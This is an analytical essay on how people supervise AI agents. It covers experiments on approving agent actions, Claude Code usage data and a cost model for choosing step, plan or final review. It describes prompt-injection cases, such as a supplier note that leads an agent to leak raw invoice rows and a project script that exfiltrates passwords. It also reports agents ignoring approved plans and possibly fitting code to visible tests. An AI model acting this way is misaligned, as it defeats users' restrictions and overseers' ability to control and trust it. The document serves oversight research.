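Even a careful reader can approve a bad action if the request doesn't contain the evidence against it. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A malicious instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, but sending the file would break the user's restriction because of the rows the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

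Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to introduce an experiment with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were harmless, and half broke the user's restrictions, either in an obvious way or because of earlier steps. Groups of 20 volunteers used four different displays:

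| Display | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

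In the invoice case, the last display shows, just above the approval buttons, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give the auditor those rows. The log contains the same facts, but the reviewer has to find and connect them.

Most of the improvement came from adding information. With the last display, volunteers approved fewer than half as many bad requests as with the short description, and they took about twice as long per decision. The evidence that reorganizing the facts helped is weaker. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 bad requests with the last display and 39 of 120 with the log, and after statistical adjustment the plausible effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests with the last display and 7 of 30 with the log.

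These results probably overstate how well human reviewers would do at work. Half of the requests were bad, so volunteers soon had reason to be suspicious, while a person at work might go weeks without seeing a bad one. The statements about combined effects were also correct, but a real system would have to generate them and might get them wrong. Hossain and colleagues built software to generate them and tested it separately, without people. It detected 107 of 120 violations. When it blocked actions automatically, unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks on an agent built on a small, older model, and completed harmless jobs fell from 104 to 100.

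### Checking the whole record

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people verify an agent's work when they can see both its result and the record of its steps. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web and records its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before.

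In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

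The researchers then showed participants finished answers with three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39 percent of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent when it was a short text with links to the evidence, and 65 percent when it was a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but participants' explanations fit the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a process can look reasonable in outline even when the agent carried out a step badly.

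For the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record and compared this new display with Magentic-UI's original one. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
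| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, so accuracy rose slightly only because they rejected fewer right answers. The new display made checking faster but also made people more confident in their mistakes. Participants could use a web browser and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. A study of 12 people could also easily miss a modest improvement.

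Watching an agent as it works can narrow a reviewer's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on mock websites with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data. The 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. They supervised it through recordings, so that everyone saw the agent behave the same way. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as refusal.

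Supervised runs avoided ten of the manipulations more often than people working alone did, and two of them less often. On the other four, both avoided the manipulation every time. Operator deserves some of the credit. When the researchers had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For those 11, supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 91 percent of the time. The results were much worse for the five that Operator had left to the user:

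| Manipulation | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage comes from only about a dozen people, so the figures are imprecise, but supervision was least reliable where the decision depended most on the person. Participants tended to look only at what the agent had selected, and several never considered the other products on the page. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants also reported noticing manipulation slightly less often when supervising than when working alone.

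### Failing to look and being unable to tell

A reviewer who catches a bad action has to read the request and recognize what is wrong with it. As a rough formula:

share caught = share read × share recognized once read

If Anthropic's testers would have recognized 90 percent of the dangerous commands they read, they must have read about 15 percent of all the dangerous commands to catch 13.6 percent. In that case, a display that made the danger obvious to every reader would raise the catch rate only to 15 percent, whereas getting testers to read every command would raise it to 90 percent. The experiment didn't record what the testers read, so the 90 and 15 percent figures are only illustrative. But the danger was plain from the text of the commands, and testers caught fewer of them later in a session, which suggests that many weren't reading the commands.

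In the invoice example, more careful reading wouldn't help, because the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

When reviewers approve actions without looking at them, the remedy is to ask them less often and only about decisions that matter. An automated check can handle routine requests before they reach a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that attackers may try to wear reviewers down.

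Better timing can also reduce the burden. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, chose when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time each check takes against the time lost when an early mistake spoils later work. In a test with 48 people, this cut completion time by 13.5 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent preferred it. The study dealt with ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would catch more dangerous actions.

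When reviewers can't tell whether a step is safe, they need more evidence, and a machine that reads the same request would lack that evidence too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build files. The command follows instructions stored in the project, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. The paper's system runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewing model a report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, the system restores the earlier state.

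They tested their system on 102 tasks in which a project's own tools concealed something harmful. The harm occurred in 7.8 percent of tasks with their system and in at least 35.3 percent with each of six existing systems, including auto mode. A trial run lets reviewers judge part of the outcome while they can still refuse. It can't do this for effects outside the isolated environment, since nobody can take back an email the agent has sent.

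The two remedies can conflict, because adding evidence to every request gives people more to read. An organization could find out which problem it has by planting two kinds of test request, some dangerous as written and others dangerous only because of earlier steps. Reviewers who miss both kinds may not be reading, while those who miss only the second kind need more evidence. In a similar comparison drawn from Hossain and colleagues' results, volunteers shown the full log approved 25 percent of the bad requests whose fault was visible in the action itself and 36 percent of those whose fault lay in earlier steps.

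## Records of how deployed agents are supervised

In the experiments, researchers decided what reviewers would see and when, but people at work can choose whether to review an agent's steps at all. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users refuse 3 percent of the agent's requests to take a single action, but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. It also reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

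Many other users have turned off part of the checking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking for permission, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that lets the agent run any Python program also lets it use Python to delete files. Altogether, 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

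### Refusing commands and refusing plans

People may read plans more carefully than commands, but Anthropic's refusal rates of 3 percent for commands and 39 percent for plans can't establish this, because the two decisions are so different. Most commands are routine, while a plan settles many choices at once and a user can object to any of them. If those percentages of commands and plans needed changing, a perfect reviewer would produce exactly the same refusal rates.

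Users can also refuse a plan as a normal part of developing it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers who question an agent's plan and refine it several times before any work starts. Users who ask for plans may also be more careful than other users, or have harder tasks.

The rates are per decision, and a session usually contains many more commands than plans. At these rates, someone who reviews one plan and 50 commands would refuse an average of 1.5 commands and 0.39 plans.

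Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers better evidence that users care most about the plan. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each by who had made it. On average, users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. This division resembles the one between headquarters and the local manager in Prendergast's Armenian project.

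### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, its automated check, by looking for serious harm in real sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyze their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was, and separately on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's production database.

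Harm of at least that severity, which the user had not explicitly requested, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These are not the rates for all sessions, and the difference could arise even if the two methods were equally safe. The following numbers are invented, except for the percentages of flagged sessions:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
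|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 317 | 833 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 20 | 20 |
| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Here the safety system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, which makes auto mode look safer than it is. If it flagged fewer, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published one. Anthropic did not report how many sessions the system flagged in each mode.

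Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so the two groups of users had chosen different methods. A developer about to change a live database might prefer to approve each command, so manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious harm. Some manual sessions may also have included commands that nobody reviewed, because many users had written rules that approved them automatically. The grading model could have made mistakes too. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, so the result doesn't depend on the cutoff of 7, but the other problems remain. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided most of them and also favored auto mode, though only on plainly dangerous commands.

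### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action runs without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the work the agent does from receiving a user's message until it next stops. In the first row, newer users are those with fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, those with around 10. The figure of over 40 percent is for users with about 750 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

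Some of the rise in interruptions would occur even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, while users who have turned approval off have to interrupt it. But this difference could explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 21 percent of turns with approval off and 1 percent with it on (assuming sessions of equal length). A gap that large seems unlikely, so other causes probably contributed.

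Anthropic mentions one possible cause, which is that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the move to automatic approval may just be people changing a setting they never wanted. The most experienced users may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the beginning, because they used it unusually often. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day.

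Users interrupt agents for many reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that people mostly correct agents after a turn ends. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts. A model classified these objections, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical, but some error from both would probably not erase a roughly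 tenfold gap.

These reviews fall between step-level and trajectory-level approval. The median turn in the SWE-chat data lasted about 20 seconds, so a user who objects at the end of a turn is judging several steps together, but usually not the whole job.

The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. In the SWE-chat data, it asked in about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies cover different users and dates, so it isn't clear which result better describes ordinary use.

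### How developers divide their supervision

Logs record when a user interrupts an agent, but not whether a user who stays silent is watching. Researchers have therefore asked developers directly. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners chose all the methods they used:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupting, redirecting or stopping the agent as it works | 69.2% |
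| Checking the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Setting limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Letting the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Reviewing changes step by step | 30.8% |

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it live and review its work afterward. The developers talked most about reviewing work afterward and rarely monitored agents live, which seems to conflict with the 69.2 percent in the survey.

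Part of the explanation may be that the interviewed developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and that twelve of them worked for the same company. But the main reason may be that the survey asked which methods people used, not how often. The SWE-chat sessions had about 13 prompts on average, so interrupting 4.5 percent of turns means roughly one interruption every two sessions. A developer who did that would reasonably report interrupting agents, even if they left most of the agents' work unwatched.

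Developers planned with agents partly to reduce later checking. They broke jobs into pieces they could test separately, and one wrote the crucial code when the agent's plan repeatedly missed what was needed. When the work was done, several treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. This was risky. One developer in the same study had seen an agent make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere in the project.

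How closely developers checked an agent's work also depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent work without supervision on a prototype meant only for a demonstration.

Developers who carefully review an agent's finished code do not necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67 percent of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what the agent did. A developer who checks only the code could miss a command that copied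 a password to an outside server, because the command might leave no trace in the code.

In agency theory, the choice of contract depends largely on the task, but the type of task made little difference to how much autonomy these developers gave their agents. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 percent of the variation in autonomy, compared with only 2.1 percent for differences between activities such as testing, planning and documentation. This is weak evidence against the theory, because "testing" covers jobs that vary a lot in how easily someone can specify the steps or judge the result, and because most of the variation remained unexplained.

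Users may not have chosen some of the settings that govern how their agents are supervised. Developers often install "skills", shared files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) analyzed 1.53 million skills and estimates that about one in 17 contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, such as telling the agent to proceed without asking. About 70 percent of these instructions apply in all circumstances. They spread mainly by copying, so a developer may install one without noticing it. The estimate is rough because, in a test, the classifier used to find these instructions missed about four in ten of them, and about three in ten of those it reported were false alarms.

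### Does a longer relationship favor judging behavior?

Eisenhardt predicts that a longer relationship favors behavior-based contracts, because the principal learns to judge the agent's behavior. By that reasoning, an experienced user of Claude Code should be better able to tell from its actions whether a job is going well. But experienced users approve individual actions less often, which seems to be the opposite of what Eisenhardt predicts.

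A user who turns off step-level approval but interrupts when the agent takes a bad approach is still judging the agent's behavior. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 percent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or had changed more than they asked for (51 percent). If experience helps people recognize these problems sooner, they can supervise behavior well with fewer checks, which would fit Eisenhardt's reasoning.

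Other findings fit it less well. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8 percent of respondents said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Some of this may be justified trust, which Eisenhardt's theory also allows for if the agent's goals match the user's, but some may be habit. A user who has learned to read an agent and one who has stopped paying attention will both approve most requests, but the first should catch more of the agent's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards. This makes it harder to believe that autonomy usually goes with more skillful supervision.

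A user's knowledge of the work can also be mistaken for knowledge of the agent. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. An accountant who knows exactly what a script must calculate can safely give the agent a longer job on the first day of using it.

The records therefore contradict Eisenhardt's prediction only if judging behavior means approving every step. Otherwise they don't show whether it is right, because none of them follow the same users over time and measure how much those users rely on the agent's conduct and how much on its results. Such a study would also need to account for model updates, which can change the agent while a user is still learning how it behaves. Users may still carry their trust over from one model to the next. Between October 2025 and January 2026,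 the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic saw no sharp change when it released new models.

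## Choosing between step, plan and trajectory approval

Many users of coding agents have stopped approving individual steps, and whether that is wise depends on the job. A rough comparison of effort and risk can show when step-level approval is worth the trouble and when reviewing the finished work is enough.

### What each kind of review costs

Suppose a job has n steps, and q is the chance that one of them is harmful and would cause a loss of L. If the user approves every step, each prompt costs c in time and attention, and the user refuses the harmful step with probability d. The expected cost is

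nc + qL(1 − d)

If the user reviews only the finished work, the review costs k and finds the harm with probability h. By then the user may be able to undo only a share s of the loss, so the expected cost is

k + qL(1 − hs)

Step review is therefore cheaper overall when

qL(d − hs) > nc − k

The left side is the extra loss that step review prevents, and the right side is the extra reviewing it takes. In agency theory's terms, d depends on how well the user can see and judge the agent's behavior, and h depends on how well the user can measure the outcome. None of Eisenhardt's eight conditions corresponds to s, although s was decisive in Ouchi's Apollo case, where nobody could undo the loss of a crew.

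In the example below, d is 0.136, the share of dangerous commands that the testers refused in Anthropic's experiment. The other values are invented: a 2 percent chance of harm (q = 0.02), 40 steps, $0.50 per prompt, $10 for the final review, and an 80 percent chance that the final review finds the harm (h = 0.8).

| Loss | Approve all 40 steps | Review the finished work |
|---|---|---|
| $500, fully reversible | $28.64 | $12 |
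| $50,000, irreversible | $884 | $1,010 |

In the reversible case, the expected loss without any review is $10, so spending $20 on prompts can't pay off even if the user catches every mistake. For this one risk, the cheapest choice would be no review. But most users have to look at the finished work anyway, so a final review adds less than $10 in cost.

In the irreversible case, a final review comes too late to prevent any of the $1,000 expected loss. Approving each step costs $20 and prevents $136 of the loss, so even inattentive approval is better than none.

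A user can also ask for prompts only where they matter most. Suppose two of the 40 steps are irreversible, and reviewers who see only those two prompts catch 60 percent of harmful steps (another invented number). The prompts cost $1, the final review costs $10 and the remaining expected loss is $400, for a total of $411. The final review prevents none of that loss, but the user would still want it to catch ordinary mistakes.

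### How much depends on the detection rate

Detection rates vary widely between experiments, so the next table changes only d and keeps the loss at $50,000. The last column shows how much of the loss the user would have to be able to undo for a final review to become cheaper.

| d | Where the rate comes from | Cost of approving every step if the loss is irreversible | Step review is cheaper if the user can undo less than |
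|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $970 | 5% |
| 0.136 | All of Anthropic's testers | $884 | 16% |
| 0.45 | Hossain and colleagues, short description of the action | $570 | 55% |
| 0.60 | Yan, people approving every action | $420 | 74% |
| 0.76 | Hossain and colleagues, display of combined effects | $260 | 94% |
| 0.89 | Anthropic's auto mode | $130 | Always cheaper |

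When nobody can undo the loss, step review ranks first at any detection rate d above 1 percent, so d hardly affects the ranking. It matters much more when the user can undo part of the loss. If the user can undo half, a final review costs $610 in total, which is less than step review at the testers' detection rate but more than step review at the lowest rate that Hossain and colleagues measured. The rates come from very different tasks, and a user can't know which one applies without testing reviewers on similar work. The table also assumes that auto mode costs $0.50 per step, which is probably far too much for an automated check.

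Prompting only at irreversible steps costs $473 less than approving everything, but $464 of that saving comes from assuming that people catch 60 percent of harmful steps instead of 13.6 percent. Only $9 comes from spending less on review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a reason to expect some improvement in the catch rate. It models reviewers who tire, and finds that the safest policy sends them only some of the agent's actions, because routine requests use up attention that the dangerous ones need. However, fewer requests didn't improve decisions in Yan's experiment, so prompting less may help only when people were getting too many requests to read.

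The user also needs to know in advance which steps are irreversible. If the system recognized only 92 percent of them, the effective detection rate would fall from 60 to about 55 percent, and the total cost would rise from $411 to $459.

The formula leaves out harmless steps that reviewers refuse. With the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 14 percent of harmless requests, which would mean about six needless refusals in a 40-step job. A detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of needless refusals. Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on projects with hidden dangers and paired each dangerous task with a safe twin. One system blocked the harmful command in 8.8 percent of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8 percent of safe ones, so its refusals did not help distinguish harmful commands from safe ones. Their own system, which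 reports what a command did in a trial run, blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of dangerous tasks and the matching command in 1.0 percent of safe ones.

Users can also underestimate q. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) describes masking, in which corrections hide how well the agent performs by itself. If an agent gets two-thirds of its work right and a reviewer fixes 70 percent of its errors, 90 percent of the delivered work is right. A manager who sees only the delivered work might conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. To estimate q, the user should count the harmful steps that reviewers stopped as well as those that got through.

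Azevedo's theory also covers how to divide limited review time across tasks. It concentrates supervised work on tasks the agent gets right about three-quarters of the time, because review finds few errors when the agent is almost always right, and too much work needs redoing when it is usually wrong. But the target is a share of correct results, and every task counts equally. When a rare mistake costs $50,000, the size of the loss matters more than how often the agent errs.

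### What plan approval adds

Plan approval takes one decision instead of 40, and the reviewer makes it before any harm occurs. It can stop a harmful step only if the plan shows the step and the reviewer recognizes it as harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the plan costs $5, half of the harmful steps appear in it, and reviewers recognize 60 percent of those. Plan approval then stops 30 percent of the harm, and its expected cost for the irreversible $50,000 loss is $705. That is lower than the expected cost of approving every step at the testers' detection rate, but higher than that of prompting at the two irreversible steps.

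The main advantage of plan approval is that it exposes misunderstandings early. It also suits a user who knows less than the agent about how to do the job but can still judge whether the proposed method is sensible.

An approved plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, tested this by having 16 developers plan new features for an open-source bookmark manager. Each developer planned one feature with the built-in plan mode of a coding agent and another with WAYPOINT, a tool that displays a plan's assumptions and lets reviewers comment on individual parts. Agents then carried out all 32 approved plans without supervision. The researchers traced 51 of the developers' requests from the approved plans into the finished work:

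| | Built-in plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Average time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

In one case, a developer had the agent plan a shared module to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent created the module, used it in one place and edited the others separately across 34 files. Most of the other requests that agents ignored under the built-in mode concerned tests or final checks. The two sets of requests differed in kind as well as number, so the gap between the tools is only a rough guide.

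All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required features, but one had left out the web and mobile parts of its approved plan, which the tests didn't cover. A reviewer who relied on only the plan or only the tests would have missed the omission, but comparing the finished work with the plan would have revealed it.

Reviewers can also approve a bad plan. Before the experiment, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or simply approving them. One interviewee recalled a plan that was impossible because of a network constraint recorded deep in another team's wiki. Claude Code users refuse 39 percent of plans, but even a careful reader can miss a false assumption. In the experiment, developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a WAYPOINT plan, but they scored no better on a quiz about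 the plan and the code.

Plan approval works best when something checks that the agent keeps to the plan. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again if the plan's scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. Software can sometimes enforce the plan directly.

### Three jobs

A company that uses an agent to pay invoices can write down most of the right steps in advance. The agent should match each invoice to an order and a delivery, check the supplier's bank account and stay within a spending limit. The company can also judge the result accurately by comparing its bank statement with its orders, but by then a fraudster may have emptied the account that received the money. Both h and task programmability are high, but s is low, so someone should approve payments before they go out.

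Instead of prompting a person for every payment, the agent can prepare a list of 30 payments for that person to approve as a whole. The payment system can then reject any payment whose amount or recipient differs from the list, so the agent can't depart from the plan. The reviewer should get a separate prompt for any new or changed bank account, since a fraudulent invoice may be correct in every other respect. As the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues suggests, the prompt should show the old and new account details together so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them.

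When an agent fixes a bug in an isolated copy of a project, nobody knows the right steps in advance because the agent must first find the fault. But tests can show whether the bug is gone, and the user can easily discard a failed attempt. Approving each of 40 edits and commands would add little, so the user should review the finished work before merging it into the main project. This review of the whole trajectory is, in effect, also step approval, because the merge is the only step with lasting consequences.

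This works only if the copy is isolated and the tests cover what matters. Anthropic describes isolated environments as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent without isolation runs a script called check-deps.py that came with the project, and the script reads a file of passwords and tries to send it out. The tests would still pass, and step approval might not help either, because the command shows only the script's name. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, found that uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analyzed. The user should also run some tests that the agent can't see or edit, in case it has fitted the code to the visible ones.

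**Writing an open-ended research report.** Neither the steps nor the result is easy to judge, as in Ouchi's research laboratory. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also gives open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, and says it needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

Approving each search wouldn't be worth that expense, because a reviewer often can't tell whether a search was worthwhile until later. It would be better to approve the plan, which settles the question, the scope and the kinds of evidence, and then review the finished report thoroughly. The report does little harm until someone acts on it, so s stays close to 1 if the review happens before then. Suppose a wrong conclusion would cost $50,000, and a quick $10 reading finds 30 percent of serious errors. With q still at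 0.02, the expected cost is $710. If a $100 review that checks claims against their sources finds 70 percent, the expected cost falls to $400. Even a thorough review can miss evidence that the agent never looked for, so the reviewer should also run some independent searches.

| Job | Right steps known in advance | Result easy to judge | Harm reversible at final review | What to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
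| Paying invoices | Mostly | Yes | Often not | The payment list, and each new or changed account |
| Fixing an isolated bug | No | Yes, with good tests | Yes | The finished work, before merging |
| Writing a research report | No | Only in part | Yes, until someone acts on it | The plan and the finished work |

### Misconduct that leaves the result intact

One objection to final review is that an agent can do something wrong and still deliver a perfect result. For example, an agent might leak a password while fixing a bug, or a refund agent might skip an identity check for a genuine customer.

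This is a strong objection to judging only results. But a trajectory-level reviewer can also search the full record for missing identity checks or unexpected connections to outside servers, much as Cao, Driouich and Thomas checked complete customer-service runs against company policy.

The objection still holds when the record doesn't show the misconduct or nobody reads it. If h is zero for a kind of harm, and the other numbers stay the same, step review at the testers' detection rate becomes cheaper than final review once the loss exceeds about $3,700. But this assumes people can recognize the harm in a single request. With a script like check-deps.py they usually can't, so d is also close to zero and neither review helps.

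In such cases it is better to prevent the harm or check for it automatically. An agent that has no access to passwords can't leak them. Anthropic's auto mode is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Automated checks can miss harm too. In tests by Wu and colleagues, auto mode often missed harm hidden in a project's own tools.

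Finding misconduct afterward is still useful if it limits the damage. A company that discovers a leaked password can change it, but can't undo whatever someone has already done with it. For rules that matter regardless of the outcome, such as a legal duty to check identity, an organization can read a random sample of complete records even when every customer is satisfied.

### How published guidance compares

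Tomašev and colleagues list 11 features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it. Several of them correspond closely to the terms in the cost comparison:

| Cost comparison | Feature in *Intelligent AI Delegation* |
|---|---|
| Size of the loss, L | Criticality |
| Chance of harm, q | Uncertainty |
| Number of steps, n | Complexity and duration |
| Detection rate of final review, h | Verifiability; subjectivity lowers it |
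| Share of the loss the user can undo, s | Reversibility |

The list leaves out the detection rate of step review, d, because it depends on the reviewer as well as the task. The paper discusses it separately, as the question of how many agents one person can oversee without too much fatigue or error.

Tomašev and colleagues consider it essential to monitor the process when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. Software can monitor a long task continuously and alert a person only when necessary, so nobody has to approve every step. Their advice therefore doesn't have to conflict with the cost comparison, in which more steps make step approval more expensive and probably less accurate. Their advice on permissions is closer to the comparison. Agents can have standing permission for routine, reversible work, but should get temporary permission for high-stakes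 work, with human approval where appropriate.

They also recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means dividing a task until someone can verify each part. This works well for code with separate tests. For a research report it could backfire, as Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts, because the agent may focus on parts that are easy to verify, such as quotations and figures, at the expense of the overall argument.

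OpenAI applied similar principles in January 2025 to Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. This led to three levels of supervision:

| Level | When it applied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before actions such as buying something or sending an email | Operator asked the user |
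| Watch mode | On sensitive sites such as email | Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page |
| Refusal | For tasks such as banking transactions or buying stocks | Operator declined the task |

Before adding these protections, OpenAI gave the model 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. This error rate is much higher than the 2 percent in the cost comparison, though the model is now almost two years old.

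OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 percent, and found that Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that required it. But a user who is asked may still miss the mistake. If users caught 60 percent of the harmful actions they were asked to confirm, they would stop about 55 percent of those that required confirmation. Watch mode has a similar weakness, because a user can stay active on a page without reading it closely.

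Operator's refusals concern whether to delegate a job at all, which the cost comparison leaves out. If the cheapest form of review still has an expected cost of $411, a user who would save only $100 by delegating should do the job themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes a way to divide a job on this basis, with the user taking over to enter passwords and payment details and the agent doing the rest.

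OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, rely less on fixed categories. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users decide what a dot may do by itself and can add their own rules, and a separate check runs before it acts. This suits people whose jobs carry different risks, but it depends on their writing good rules. Yan's participants found that difficult, and they chose "ask" for most of their rules.

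The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, accepts that people can't approve every action in a long job. It recommends choosing the points for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

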